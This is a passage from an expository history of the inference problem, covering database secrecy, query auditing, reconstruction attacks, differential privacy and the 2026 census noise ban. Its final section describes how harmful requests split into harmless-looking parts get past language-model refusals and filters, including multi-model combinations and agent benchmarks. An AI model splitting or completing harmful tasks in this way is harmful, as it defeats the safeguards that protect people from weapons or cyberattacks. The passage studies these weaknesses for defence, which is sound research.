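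Checks of this kind can require a lot of computation because the danger lies in combinations of answers. For 1,000 queries, a monitor that compared every pair of answers would make 499,500 comparisons. Examining every group of three as well would add about 166 million checks.

Marks went further and proposed searching the data for every rule that connected low facts to high ones. Attackers could already do something similar with knowledge discovery, the automated search for patterns now usually called data mining, and Marks pointed out that they could leave a computer running for days. But the defender could see the secret data, and so could search directly for rules that led to them.

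In Marks (1996), in *Inference in MLS database systems*, where MLS stands for multilevel secure, the argument rests on a concept from logic called material implication. A rule of the form "if P, then Q" holds as a material implication unless there is a case where P is true and Q is false. It doesn't matter whether P causes Q or has anything to do with it. Consider four flights, with low data in every column except the cargo:

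| Flight | Base | Aircraft | Cargo (secret) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | North | Heavy | Weapons |
| 102 | North | Heavy | Weapons |
| 103 | North | Light | Food |
| 104 | South | Heavy | Food |

Every heavy aircraft that leaves from North carries weapons, so the database contains a rule for inferring a secret from low data. Neither condition is enough alone, because flight 103 leaves from North without weapons and flight 104 uses a heavy aircraft without carrying any. The administrator can remove this inference channel by hiding the aircraft column.

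Marks's guarantee is based on the false rules. Flight 103 left from North with food on board, so no sound argument can show that every flight from North carries weapons. However many outside facts an argument uses, it can't lead from a true statement to a false one if those facts are true and each step is valid. A program therefore doesn't need to know the outside facts. It only needs to check the starting statement and the conclusion, which it can do if both are in the database.

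The guarantee covers only what a user can prove. If 19 out of 20 flights from North carried weapons, the rule about North would be false, but a user who guessed that a flight from North carried weapons would usually be right. The guarantee also depends on the current data, because the rule would become true if the air base cancelled flight 103.

Outside knowledge about a single record is harder to deal with. Suppose the administrator has hidden the aircraft column, but a user near the runway sees that flight 101 is a heavy aircraft. If the user also knows that heavy aircraft from North carry weapons, the user can infer that flight 101 carries weapons. This doesn't contradict Marks, because the user has proved something about flight 101 and not about every flight from North. The rule "if the flight is number 101, it carries weapons" was already true in the database, as is any rule that correctly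 describes one record. A strict administrator would have to treat every such rule as a possible channel, which would mean hiding the flight numbers.

Marks recognized that many of the rules would be coincidences, and said that somebody would have to evaluate each one. If the program found no rule between two sets of data, that excluded a chain of reasoning between them. But if it did find one, a user might still have no way to discover it. The guarantee also holds only if both the secret and the fact the user starts from are in the database, because otherwise the program can't check both ends of the chain.

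### The 1996 report

Ashby and colleagues wrote their report as a companion to the US government's standards for secure databases. Those standards had no requirements for inference or aggregation, and the report added none. It advised database designers to identify what they needed to protect, estimate the risk that somebody would infer it, and choose controls they could afford.

The report concluded that the database products then available could not solve the inference problem. It argued that no general solution was feasible because no system could account for outside knowledge and human reasoning. Unlike Thuraisingham's undecidability proof, this was a practical argument, and it applied even to a small database whose rules a program could check completely. The existing tools were partial solutions that complemented each other, but each was highly specialized, and none handled every type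 of inference.

On aggregation, the report treated data association as a matter of good table design. It treated cardinal aggregation as a problem that still needed research, even though its survey included Motro and colleagues' accounting method.

Ashby and colleagues did not expect auditing to fill the gap. Few tools could analyse the records automatically, so a security officer usually did it by hand, long after the event. Ashby and colleagues doubted that the officer would have the time or skill to notice anything but an obvious attempt. A determined user could also avoid detection by collecting the data slowly. If an alarm went off at 50 directory entries a day, a user who took 20 a day would have all 6,000 in 300 days. Ten users who split the entries between them and each took 20 a day would need 30 days.

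A more secure computer didn't help either. Under the government's rating scheme, A1 was the highest grade, and B1 was the lowest that required a system to enforce secrecy labels. An A1 rating gave more assurance that a system enforced the labels correctly, but users could still infer secrets when it did. Ashby and colleagues therefore judged an A1 system "just as effective (or ineffective)" at preventing this as a B1 system. They assigned the problem to the people who designed and approved each database, because only those people knew what the data meant.

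### Slow adoption

By 1994 companies were selling multilevel databases, but the Defense Department was slow to adopt them. In a paper in Notargiacomo's volume, Judith Froscher and Oliver Costich of the Naval Research Laboratory described a "chicken and egg problem" in which vendors wanted to see demand before they invested and users wanted to see working systems before they switched. Users were also reluctant to give up recent advances in ordinary software, which were hard to add to multilevel systems.

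Sandhu noted that most of the research assumed a separate label for every entry, whereas the new products put a single label on each row. An administrator who wanted to follow DISSECT's advice to hide a single column would first have to move it to a separate table.

Froscher and Costich promoted a simpler design called SINTRA, which uses separate computers for different secrecy levels and copies low data to the higher ones. Secret data never reach the low computer, so a malicious program there can't steal them. But the low computer holds all the low data, and its users can still combine them.

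## Proofs about disclosure, 2000–2026: hard limits and differential privacy

In 1996 Ashby and colleagues gave up on a general solution to the inference problem because no system could account for what users already knew. Researchers on statistical databases faced the same obstacle, and from 2000 they began to prove what it made impossible. Until then, researchers would propose a control and others would find a way around it. The new proofs covered whole classes of controls, including ones nobody had invented yet. Dwork, in *Ask a Better Question, Get a Better Answer*, gives much of the credit to cryptographic techniques for reasoning about leaks.

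### Auditing yes-or-no data

The audit expert of 1982 calculated whether a new total would reveal anybody's salary, on the assumption that a salary could be any number. But many secrets have only two possible values, such as whether a patient has a certain disease. Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, gives an example that shows why this matters. Suppose a hospital records 1 for a patient with the disease and 0 for one without it, and a user gets three totals:

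Ann + Bob + Dan = 1
Bob + Carol = 1
Ann + Carol = 1

If the values could be any numbers, these equations would have infinitely many solutions. For example, Ann, Bob and Carol could each be ½ and Dan 0. The audit expert would therefore release all three totals. But each value must be 0 or 1. The last two equations mean that Ann and Bob have the same value, and it can't be 1 because the first total would then be at least 2. So Ann and Bob are healthy, and Carol and Dan have the disease.

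In 2000 Jon Kleinberg, Christos Papadimitriou and Prabhakar Raghavan proved that deciding whether such totals reveal anyone's value is coNP-complete. If the totals reveal nobody's value, there is a short proof. For each patient, it gives two lists of everyone's values that fit every total, one in which the patient has the disease and one in which the patient doesn't. However, nobody knows a fast general way to find these lists or show that they don't exist. Trying every combination of values for 100 patients would take about 10³⁰ steps.

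They also found a quick, conservative test. The auditor releases the totals if every patient has a counterpart with the opposite value who belongs to exactly the same groups. Swapping their values would leave every total unchanged, so no user can tell which of the two is ill. The test blocks some harmless questions, and the auditor has to look at the patients' real values to apply it, which creates another leak.

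### Refusals that leak

Suppose an auditor refuses a question only if the true answer would reveal somebody's value. A user asks for the highest of three salaries, *a*, *b* and *c*, and gets 9. The user then asks for the highest of *a* and *b*. If the answer is also 9, it doesn't reveal any of the three salaries, so the auditor gives it. If it is lower, *c* must be 9, so the auditor refuses. The user can infer from the refusal that *c* is 9.

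Shmatikov gives a worse example from Kobbi Nissim. Three numbers add up to 15, and the auditor refuses to give the largest. If the largest were more than 5, the answer would leave several possibilities open and the auditor would not refuse. The refusal therefore reveals that all three numbers are 5.

A refusal can also become useful later, when a user combines it with other information. Suppose salaries run from 0 to 100 (in thousands), and the auditor has to stop users from working out any salary to within 1 in either direction. A user asks for the combined salary of Ann and Bob, and the auditor refuses. Their total must be at most 2 or at least 198, because any other total would leave a range wider than 2 for each salary. The user then learns that Bob and Carol earn 50 together. Bob therefore earns at most 50, which rules out a total of 198 or more for him and Ann. So Ann and Bob earn at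 most 2 each, and Carol earns between 48 and 50.

Earlier researchers had overlooked this problem. Krishnaram Kenthapadi points out in *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy* that an attacker could use some of their auditors to compromise a large share of the people in the data. In 2005 Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Nissim introduced simulatable auditing, in which the auditor decides whether to answer without looking at the data. It uses only the questions and the earlier answers, which the user also has, so the user could run the same program and predict every refusal. In the example with *a*, *b* and *c*, the auditor always refuses the second question because at least one possible answer would reveal *c*. It therefore refuses even when the answer is 9, which would be harmless.

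The audit expert already met this standard for totals, since its grid records who is in each group and not what they earn. For yes-or-no values, a strict auditor that ignores the data has to refuse every count, because any count could turn out to include everybody in the group, which would reveal all their values. Kenthapadi also describes a looser, probabilistic definition of compromise, meant to overcome the strict one's limits.

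*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* describes a different auditor, which computes everything each refusal reveals and uses this, along with past answers, to decide whether to answer the next question. This may allow more answers, but users can defeat both this method and simulatable auditing by pooling their answers, as they could with the audit expert.

### Rebuilding a database from noisy answers

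Adding noise looked like the best option in 1989, but nobody knew how much noise was enough. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim gave a partial answer in 2003. In their model, each of *n* people has a secret value of 0 or 1. The attacker asks how many people in various groups have a 1, and the system gives each answer with an error of at most *E*.

By their first theorem, an attacker who asks about every possible group can recover the secrets of all but 4*E* people. With 100 patients and errors of up to 5, the attacker can recover the secrets of at least 80.

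The attacker picks any list of 0s and 1s that fits all the noisy answers to within *E*. Such a list always exists, because the true one fits. The chosen list can be wrong about at most 4*E* people. If it were wrong about more, more than 2*E* of the errors would be in the same direction, for example a 0 in place of a 1. The attacker has asked about every group, including the group of people with errors in that direction. For that group, the true count and the chosen list's count would differ by more than 2*E*, so no answer could be within *E* of both, and the attacker would not have picked that list.

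For 100 patients this attack takes 2¹⁰⁰ questions, which is impractical. Dinur and Nissim's second theorem describes a practical attack that works if the errors are well below √*n*. The attacker asks about randomly chosen groups, using a number of questions proportional to *n*, and then quickly finds a good list with linear programming, a standard method for solving large sets of inequalities.

The proof uses the way random errors partly cancel. If a list is wrong about *m* people, a random group will contain some whose 1s have become 0s and some with the reverse, and the two counts will typically differ by about √*m*. Noise much smaller than that can't hide the difference, so over many groups a bad list fails. The number of people the attacker gets wrong is at most about *E*², up to a constant factor. The threshold becomes stricter, as a share of the data, as a database grows:

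| People in the database | √*n* | As a share of the database |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020), in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, stress that the attacker can describe people by characteristics, such as blue eyes, brown hair and a birthday in August, instead of naming them, as long as the resulting groups are varied enough. This weakens Adam and Wortmann's argument that attacks with systems of equations would be rare because few users could choose the exact members of a group. Giving a few wildly wrong answers wouldn't protect the data either, because the fast attack works even if only 75% of the answers are accurate. Some of the same researchers used such attacks to reconstruct data from Diffix, a commercial system meant to prevent reconstruction with less noise than the theory required.

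Some families of questions, such as histograms that put each person in one category, are exceptions and are safe with much less noise. Noise above the threshold also doesn't guarantee privacy. Cohen and colleagues imagine a system that deletes a random half of the records and calculates every answer from the rest. No attacker could reconstruct 75% of the database, but the system might reveal everything about the people in the remaining half.

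### What no release can prevent

Dalenius had also suggested in 1977 that access to a database should not let anyone learn something about a person that they couldn't have learned without it. In the mid-2000s Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proved that no useful database can meet this goal against every possible piece of outside knowledge.

Suppose an employer knows that Ann earns $3,000 more than the average engineer in her town, but doesn't know the average. If a statistical office then publishes an average of $61,000, the employer can work out that Ann earns $64,000. This would be true even if she never answered the survey, so deleting her record or hiding her in a larger group would not protect her salary.

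The general argument works for any secret. A useful release has to tell people something they couldn't have predicted. Dwork and Naor treat this unpredictable part as the key to a cipher. If the published figure is 817 and the secret is 52, the dangerous piece of outside knowledge is the number 869, described as the sum of the two. Without the release, 869 is worthless, and with it, anyone can subtract 817 and get 52. (A longer version of the proof deals with noisy releases, from which users learn the figure only approximately.)

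Nobody is likely to come across a number like 869 by chance, so the proof does not show that every release is dangerous in practice. But it does mean that any guarantee has to exclude something. The closed-world assumption excluded what users knew from other sources, and Dwork and others excluded harm that would have happened anyway.

### Differential privacy

In 2006 Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith proposed differential privacy. It compares what a system would publish with one person's data and without it. A randomized method *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases *D* and *D*′ that differ by one person's data, and for every set *S* of possible results,

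Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

The inequality must hold in both directions. If ε is 0.1, *e*^ε is about 1.105, so adding or removing one person can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.105. *Auditing Private Prediction* explains that when ε is small, an adversary cannot confidently tell which of the two databases the method used. This holds even if the adversary knows every other record.

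The usual method for a count is to add random error from a Laplace distribution, in which the probability density of an error *x* is proportional to *e*^(−ε|*x*|). One person changes a count by at most 1, so they shift the distribution by at most 1 and change its density at any point by a factor of at most *e*^ε. With ε = 0.1, the standard deviation of the error is about 14. An error of that size hides whether the number of 42-year-old men at the ABC company with schizophrenia is zero or one, but a count of 10,000 patients is typically off by only 0.14%.

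Totals of money need more noise, because one person can have a large effect. The administrator first caps each salary, say at $200,000, and then adds Laplace noise with a standard deviation of about $2.8 million (for ε = 0.1). This noise makes the result useless for a company of 100 people who earn $5 million between them, but its standard deviation is less than 0.06% of the total for a workforce of 100,000 who earn $5 billion.

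Warner's 1965 survey method also fits the definition. If the system flips 20% of the entries, a recorded "yes" is four times as likely when the true answer is "yes" as when it is "no" (80% against 20%). ε is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39.

Differential privacy limits only the extra risk from taking part, which is a narrower guarantee than most people's idea of privacy. Suppose a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer then charges a known smoker more. The smoker is worse off, but differential privacy allows this because the study would have found the same thing without that smoker's data. It also allows Palley and Simonoff's attack of 1987, which uses average salaries to estimate withheld figures.

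Protection also weakens for facts about several people. For a group of *k* people, ε becomes *k*ε. With ε = 0.1, the bound for a household of five is *e*^0.5, or about 1.65. For a group of 100 it is about 22,000, which is almost no protection. Differential privacy would therefore do little to hide how many staff an agency has, because that total depends on thousands of records.

### Adding up the answers

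Differential privacy also allows an administrator to add up the risk from many answers. If one answer has a bound of ε₁ and another has ε₂, the two together have a bound of ε₁ + ε₂, because the probability ratios multiply. Fifty answers at ε = 0.1 therefore give a total of 5, and the bound on the ratio grows from about 1.1 to about 148. The last column in this table starts from an attacker who thinks it equally likely that a person is or isn't in the database, and gives the highest confidence the attacker can reach that the person is in it:

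| Answers at ε = 0.1 | Total ε | Bound on the ratio | Attacker's highest confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 10 | 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 50 | 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 100 | 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

These are worst cases, and a real attacker may learn much less. But repeating one question shows why the total has to grow. If the system draws new noise each time, asking for the same count 50 times and averaging the results reduces the typical error from 14 to 2. Rewording the question got around Denning's 1980 sampling method, but it makes no difference here because each new answer adds to the total.

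An administrator can set a limit on total ε, called a privacy budget, and stop answering once users reach it. With a budget of 1, the system can give ten answers at ε = 0.1 or 50 at ε = 0.02, but each of the 50 counts has a typical error of about 71. A relaxed definition lets the bound fail with a tiny probability, δ, so that total ε grows more slowly over long sequences of answers. For 500 answers at ε = 0.1, simple addition gives a total of 50, while the standard formula with δ at one in a million gives about 17.

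The guarantee also withstands anything users do with the results afterwards, as *The Geometry of Differential Privacy* (2012) notes. They can combine the answers with voter lists, newspapers or each other's notes without raising the bound. Pooling is harmless in this sense only if the budget covers all users together. If each of ten users has a separate budget of 1, their pooled answers have a total ε of 10. A shared budget avoids this, but then the first few users may spend it all and leave nothing for the rest. (Researchers have since proposed similar bounds on what a language model leaks over many answers.)

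A privacy budget therefore works better for an office that publishes a single set of tables than for a system that answers questions indefinitely. Everyone gets the same tables, so readers gain nothing by pooling them, and the office can decide in advance how to divide the budget.

### The US census

The largest test of these ideas began when the US Census Bureau attacked its own data. For the 2010 census, the Bureau had swapped the records of some households with those of similar households elsewhere and published detailed tables for every census block, the smallest area it uses. In 2018 its researchers treated the tables as a set of equations and worked out a record of block, sex, age, race and ethnicity for each of the 308.7 million people in the country.

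The reconstructed record matched the confidential one on all five characteristics for 46% of the population, or 71% if age could be off by one year. The researchers then compared the reconstructed records with commercial databases that contained names and addresses. They found 138 million apparent identifications and used the confidential files to confirm 52 million of them, or 17% of the population. John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, led the adoption of differential privacy for the 2020 census.

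Critics questioned whether the experiment had shown a real threat. About 62% of the apparent identifications were wrong, and an outsider could not have told which. The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper argued that the Bureau should have checked how many matches would occur by chance. Many blocks contain people of nearly every common age, and most residents of those blocks have the same race, so a made-up record will often match somebody. In Ruggles and Van Riper's simulation, chance accounted for most of the matches.

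Abowd and colleagues answered both points in 2023. Using only 34 of the published tables, they found that an attacker could verify from the tables alone that every reconstructed record was correct in 70% of the blocks, which were home to 97 million people. In those blocks, 3.4 million people were the only person of their age and sex in their block and differed from the block's most common race and ethnicity. The attack inferred their race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy, while guessing the most common race and ethnicity would have been wrong for all of them. This is a much stronger result than the original 17%, though for a much smaller group. The Bureau has a legal duty to keep a person's race confidential, even though it may not seem very sensitive.

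Early tests of the new system also alarmed many users, who feared that the figures would be too inaccurate for small places. Some of the error came from a later step, in which the Bureau adjusted the noisy counts so that none was negative and the tables added up. This tended to raise small counts and lower large ones. The Bureau responded to these fears by increasing the privacy budget, and it added no noise to the state populations that determine seats in Congress. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports that Alabama officials sued unsuccessfully to block the system, and that states across the country used the noisy data to draw their voting districts.

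The larger budget exposed the Bureau to the opposite criticism. For the redistricting tables about people, ε was 17.14, with a very small δ, so the ratio bound was about 28 million, which is almost no guarantee by the standard of the table above. The bound describes the worst case, and most attacks fall far short of it, so the Bureau has to defend the system with tests as well as the theorem. Abowd and colleagues found that the 2020 system protected against attacks based on reconstruction, while more swapping, with similar accuracy, did not. Suppressing cells gave partial protection but made the tables unusable for redistricting.

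### The 2026 ban on noise

On 4 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned the method. Its *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) prohibits "noise infusion" in any statistical product of the Census Bureau or the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The agencies must prefer coarsening, which means publishing less detail through rounding, grouping or ranges, and may suppress figures only as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that the ban also covers record swapping and synthetic data, so the method used in 2010 is no longer available either.

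A Commerce Department spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, told NPR that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the department's figures, but did not respond when asked for examples. In The Census Project's *STANDARD DEVIATIONS* (2026), Bureau officials similarly say that noise changes the published figures in ways that are hard to explain to users. This complaint is reasonable, because readers can take it as true that a town has between 20 and 30 elderly residents, but they have to understand something about probability to interpret a noisy count of 26.

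However, the order can't remove the trade-off. Dinur and Nissim's theorems apply to errors of any kind, including rounding, so publishing nearly exact answers to too many questions still allows reconstruction. Without random noise, an office has to publish fewer or less detailed figures. Coarse tables can also reveal information about individuals when users combine them. If one table counts 41 people aged 20 to 29 in a town and another counts 42 aged 20 to 30, exactly one resident is 30. The Bureau has to check all its publications for such pairs, because exact figures have no ε to add up.

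The loss will mainly affect small places and small groups. Beth Jarosz of the Association of Public Data Users told NPR that the Bureau might not be able to publish data for counties with only a couple of hundred people. Abowd said that the 2030 redistricting data would need a complete redesign, and that most political mapmakers would probably find heavily coarsened data unusable. Bureau officials have conceded that the rule will prevent them from publishing some data, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026).

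Privacy could also suffer if the Bureau tries to keep publishing the same amount. Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, point out that the order moves the Bureau closer to the standards of the 1980 census, which the Bureau's own simulated attacks had shown were insufficient. In *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products" (DAO 216-26)* (2026), APDU, the association to which Jarosz belongs, expects less privacy, less usable data, or both. Georgetown CCF, in *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026), also objects that the order took effect immediately, without public comment, and overrode the agencies' technical experts.

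The first visible effect came in August 2026, when the Bureau indefinitely postponed the yearly figures from the American Community Survey, which many local governments and businesses use for planning. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of over 800 organizations, blamed the order in a letter to the commerce secretary. The figures came out on 29 October, and Census State Data Centers (2026) described them as the survey's first release under the new policy. They cover areas with at least 65,000 people, or 20,000 for a shorter set of tables, according to a notice from the Census Bureau (2026). The five-year figures will be a harder test of the policy because they include much smaller places. On 4 December the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working toward releasing them in January 2027.

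The order doesn't affect data that the Bureau has already published, including data from the 2020 census. The Bureau is phasing in the new methods for the survey and expects to finish by 2029. It plans to release trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and ask for public comments. A new administration could revoke the order before that census.

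## Language models, 2023–2026: harm assembled from permitted answers

A privacy budget limits what users can learn about the people in a database. The provider of a language model needs to withhold other information, such as instructions for a weapon or a cyberattack. The model composes each answer on request, so the provider has no stored entries to label or records to add noise to. Instead, providers train models to refuse harmful requests, and they add filters that classify requests and answers by their meaning.

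### What filters cannot do

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a filter as a function that passes on any text in a set *P* of permitted texts and replaces any other text with a permitted one, such as "I am unable to answer". The paper calls this semantic censorship if membership in *P* depends on a text's meaning, and offers two proofs that semantic censorship can't be perfect.

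One proof uses Rice's theorem of 1953, which extends Turing's result from whether a program stops to almost any question about what it computes. Models can write programs, so a filter that had to catch every program with a forbidden effect would have to solve an undecidable problem, as would Thuraisingham's security checker. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but they point to virus detection as a sign that the problem is hard in practice too.

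The other proof assumes that a model can write its answers in any code the user chooses, and that the filter has no access to the code. Any harmless text could then be an encoded version of a forbidden one, so a filter that had to be certain would have to block everything or allow everything. The proof covers only filters that check the answer alone. Glukhov and colleagues say it would not apply to a filter that checks the request and the answer together.

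Their argument about split requests doesn't need secret codes. They write a forbidden text as

*w* = *S*(*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ)

where each *e* is a permitted part and *S* is the structure that joins them. In the tutoring example, the parts are the crossing points, the area of 7.5 under the line and the area of 3 under the parabola. *S* is the instruction to subtract one area from the other. The filter checks each part and correctly finds it harmless. It can't check *S*, because the student never types it.

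Any forbidden text can be split into permitted parts, because a useful model must be allowed to output single letters. But a user who can put the letters in the right order already knows the text and gains nothing from the model. Glukhov and colleagues make this point themselves, and it limits what their formula proves. The danger depends on how much of the knowledge is in the parts and how much the user has to supply, as the student in the exam question supplied the idea of subtracting the areas.

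A provider could get a guarantee by approving a fixed list of requests and answers and checking every combination. But the model would then be little more than a lookup table, and with a list of 1,000 answers, the provider would have about 8 trillion groups of five to check. Glukhov and colleagues concluded that providers should treat the problem as computer security, using access controls and user monitoring, rather than expect a better classifier to solve it. They later revised the argument as a position paper, *Fundamental Limitations of LLM Censorship Necessitate New Approaches* (2024), which called for new definitions of what a filter should achieve.

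### Measuring the leak

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, gave such a definition by distinguishing two kinds of adversary. A security adversary wants the model to produce a particular forbidden output, and either succeeds or fails. An inferential adversary wants to become more confident of the right answer to a forbidden question, and can do so even if no single output is forbidden.

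Suppose the question has one right answer. Let *p*₀ be the adversary's confidence in it before using the model, and *p*₁ the confidence afterwards. The leakage is

*p*₁ × log(*p*₁ / *p*₀)

With the logarithm alone, a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% would count the same as a rise from 10% to 90%, because both are ninefold. Multiplying by *p*₁ makes the second rise count 100 times as much as the first.

To apply this to the tutoring example, suppose the exam offers eight possible answers, from 1.5 to 12 in steps of 1.5, and the student has no idea which is right. With logarithms to base 2, the leakage is in bits:

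| What the tutor has told the student | Student's confidence in 4.5 | Leakage so far |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.5% | 0 |
| The crossing points | 12.5% | 0 |
| Also the area under the line (7.5) | 25% | 0.25 |
| Also the area under the parabola (3) | 100% | 3 |

The area under the line rules out the four options of 7.5 or more, because the enclosed area is only part of that area. The last answer appears to cause nearly all the harm, but it would not have ruled out any option by itself. If the student had asked for the parabola before the line, the area under the line would have appeared to be the dangerous answer.

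Denning and Morgenstern's 1986 measure also came from information theory, but it counted any reduction in uncertainty. Glukhov and colleagues count only growing confidence in the forbidden answer, so becoming sure of a wrong answer adds nothing to the leakage.

Both measures depend on what the user believed beforehand, which a provider can't observe. Glukhov and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by using small language models as the adversaries, because researchers can read a model's confidence in each possible answer directly. They started from 99 multiple-choice questions in biology and chemistry that a safety filter had flagged as unsafe. For each question, the small models typically sent six related questions to a larger, filtered model.

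In biology, splitting the question produced an average leakage of 0.95 from one small model, compared with 0.43 for an automated method that tries to make the model answer the forbidden question outright. (With natural logarithms, a rise in confidence from 25% to 81% would score about 0.95.) Splitting leaked more in all four such comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in three. It also set off the filters less often.

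### A bound and what it costs

Glukhov and colleagues then worked out a guarantee that a provider could give. The provider chooses a leakage limit, ε, and a set of possible adversaries who know different things. The guarantee holds for *k* questions if the average leakage is at most ε for every adversary in the set and every choice of questions.

Nobody can check every combination of *k* questions, so their theorem starts from single answers. If each answer leaks at most ε on average, then

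leakage from *k* answers ≤ *k*ε + *D*

The term *D* adds up how much each answer depends on the earlier ones, given the forbidden answer. Differential privacy needs no such term. *D* is zero if the forbidden answer determines all the others, or if the others are independent of each other given the forbidden answer.

The tutoring example meets neither condition. Somebody who knows that the enclosed area is 4.5 still doesn't know the area under the line. Once they learn that it is 7.5, they can work out that the area under the parabola is 3. None of the three answers leaks more than 0.25 bits by itself, so *k*ε is 0.75. Together they leak 3 bits, and *D* has to account for the other 2.25. The theorem concerns averages and this is a single case, but it shows why *D* matters. A provider who tested the answers one at a time would measure only the leakage covered by *k*ε and miss *D*.

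Glukhov and colleagues propose a mechanism, modelled on randomized surveys like Warner's, to keep single answers within the leakage limit ε. The system gives the model's real answer with probability *t* and otherwise returns a blank. If *L* is the largest leakage any single answer could cause, then *t* = ε/*L*, or 1 if *L* is below ε.

Suppose the tutor refuses the exam question itself and its provider sets the leakage limit ε at 0.25 bits. If the provider considers only students who start with no information, none of the three answers leaks more than the limit, so the tutor gives all three and the student gets full marks.

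The provider could also guard against a student who already has two of the answers from friends. If the missing answer is the area under the line, getting it raises that student's confidence from 12.5% to 100%, which leaks 3 bits. Then *t* = 0.25/3, and the tutor answers only one question in twelve, even for honest students. A persistent student who asks each of the three questions 30 times still has about an 80% chance of getting all three answers. The theorem still holds, but its bound for 90 questions, *k*ε, is 22.5 bits, and there were only 3 bits to protect.

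Another theorem in the paper proves a limit on how useful any mechanism with this guarantee can be. Honest users lose most when they want information similar to what the adversary wants. The tutor would therefore be less helpful to a student revising areas between curves, but could still help freely with history.

### Two models that are safe separately

Glukhov and colleagues assumed that the adversary gets its difficult answers from one model. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, considered users who can choose among several. They observed that many harmful tasks combine difficult work that is harmless with easy work that is harmful. A strong model can do the difficult work but refuses the harmful work, which is easy enough for a weak open model that refuses very little.

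Suppose the student also has an old homework program with no rule against exam questions. It can subtract, but it can't find the area under a curve. If a tester gives the exam question to each, the tutor refuses and the program gets it wrong, so both pass. But the student can still get the answer by asking the tutor for the two areas and having the program subtract them.

In Jones and colleagues' formal version, the adversary chooses a model and a request at each step, sees the output, and wins by producing something that meets a stated harmful condition. Their main result comes from 300 test cases in which the goal was software with a deliberate security flaw. Alone, Llama 2 70B, the weak model, succeeded in 2% of cases and Claude 3 Opus, the strong one, in none, but together they succeeded in 43%.

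Jones and colleagues also divided the task but gave all the parts to the same model. Llama reached 3.3% and Opus stayed at zero, so the gain came from combining the models and not from the division alone. Claude 3 Opus also wrote the test cases, and GPT-4 graded the results. The researchers accepted both limitations because human experts would have cost too much.

### From answers to agents

The models in these studies are now several generations old, and in most of the tests they were asked for text, code or an image that a person would still have to use. Later work tests agents, which are models that operate software and carry out tasks themselves. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, introduces DecompBench, a benchmark of 253 harmful tasks set in a test environment with databases, file storage and messaging.

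The researchers gave each task to seven agents, first whole and then as a series of about six parts. They cleared the conversation after every part, as if each request came from a different account, but kept the agent's changes to files and databases.

| Result | Whole task | In parts |
|---|---|---|
| Refused (six agents) | 88–96% | 6–17% |
| Fully carried out (six agents) | At most 2.8% | 43–68% |
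| Refused (Qwen3-Coder-30B) | 24% | 2% |
| Fully carried out (Qwen3-Coder-30B) | 16% | 32% |

The six agents included GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, so the weakness was still present in 2026 models. Three filter models that saw each part without its context classified about 97% of the parts as harmless. People who checked a sample mostly agreed, which suggests that a better filter for single requests would block little more.

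When agents failed at a divided task, it was usually because they couldn't operate the software. Refusals accounted for 3% to 32% of the failures, depending on the agent. GPT-5.6 and Opus 5 completed fewer divided tasks than smaller models from the same companies, which Kothamasu and colleagues attribute to overthinking rather than caution.

The benchmark's designers chose tasks that divide this well, so its results can't show how many harmful goals do. Some systems divide requests themselves, by planning a job and assigning the steps to several agents. In *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested a small sample of 14 business scenarios and found that 71% of requests produced plans that broke the rules, although every step passed six families of classifiers.

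Attackers have divided tasks outside the laboratory too. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organizations and divided its attacks into tasks that each looked legitimate alone. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026), a study of logs that hackers left behind, reported that dividing tasks was one of several methods that worked for them.

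### How much help the parts add

A permitted answer adds little danger if the user could easily have found it elsewhere. In the leakage formula, *p*₀ is higher when the answer is easier to find without the model. If the student has a free graphing calculator that displays the enclosed area, *p*₀ is already 100%, and the tutor leaks nothing however many parts it answers. If a textbook would narrow the options to two, *p*₀ is 50% and the leakage is 1 bit instead of 3.

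The main experiments did not use this baseline. Glukhov and colleagues measured leakage against a small model's answers without a search engine, so their results count anything the model could have looked up as leakage. Jones and colleagues and Kothamasu and colleagues compared models only with other models. Quist's objection to classified compilations, that withholding a collection may achieve little if every part is public, therefore applies here too.

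*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) offers a more direct comparison with search engines. Novices with ordinary internet access got about 5% of answers right, while those with language models got over 17%. Models can evidently add much to a search engine, at least for written questions, but the study measured the help novices got from models overall, not from splitting requests.

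In the trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 novices did laboratory work over eight weeks, some with the internet alone and others also with models whose safety classifiers were off. A similar trial with a third group, using models with the classifiers on, would show how much help people can get from permitted answers.

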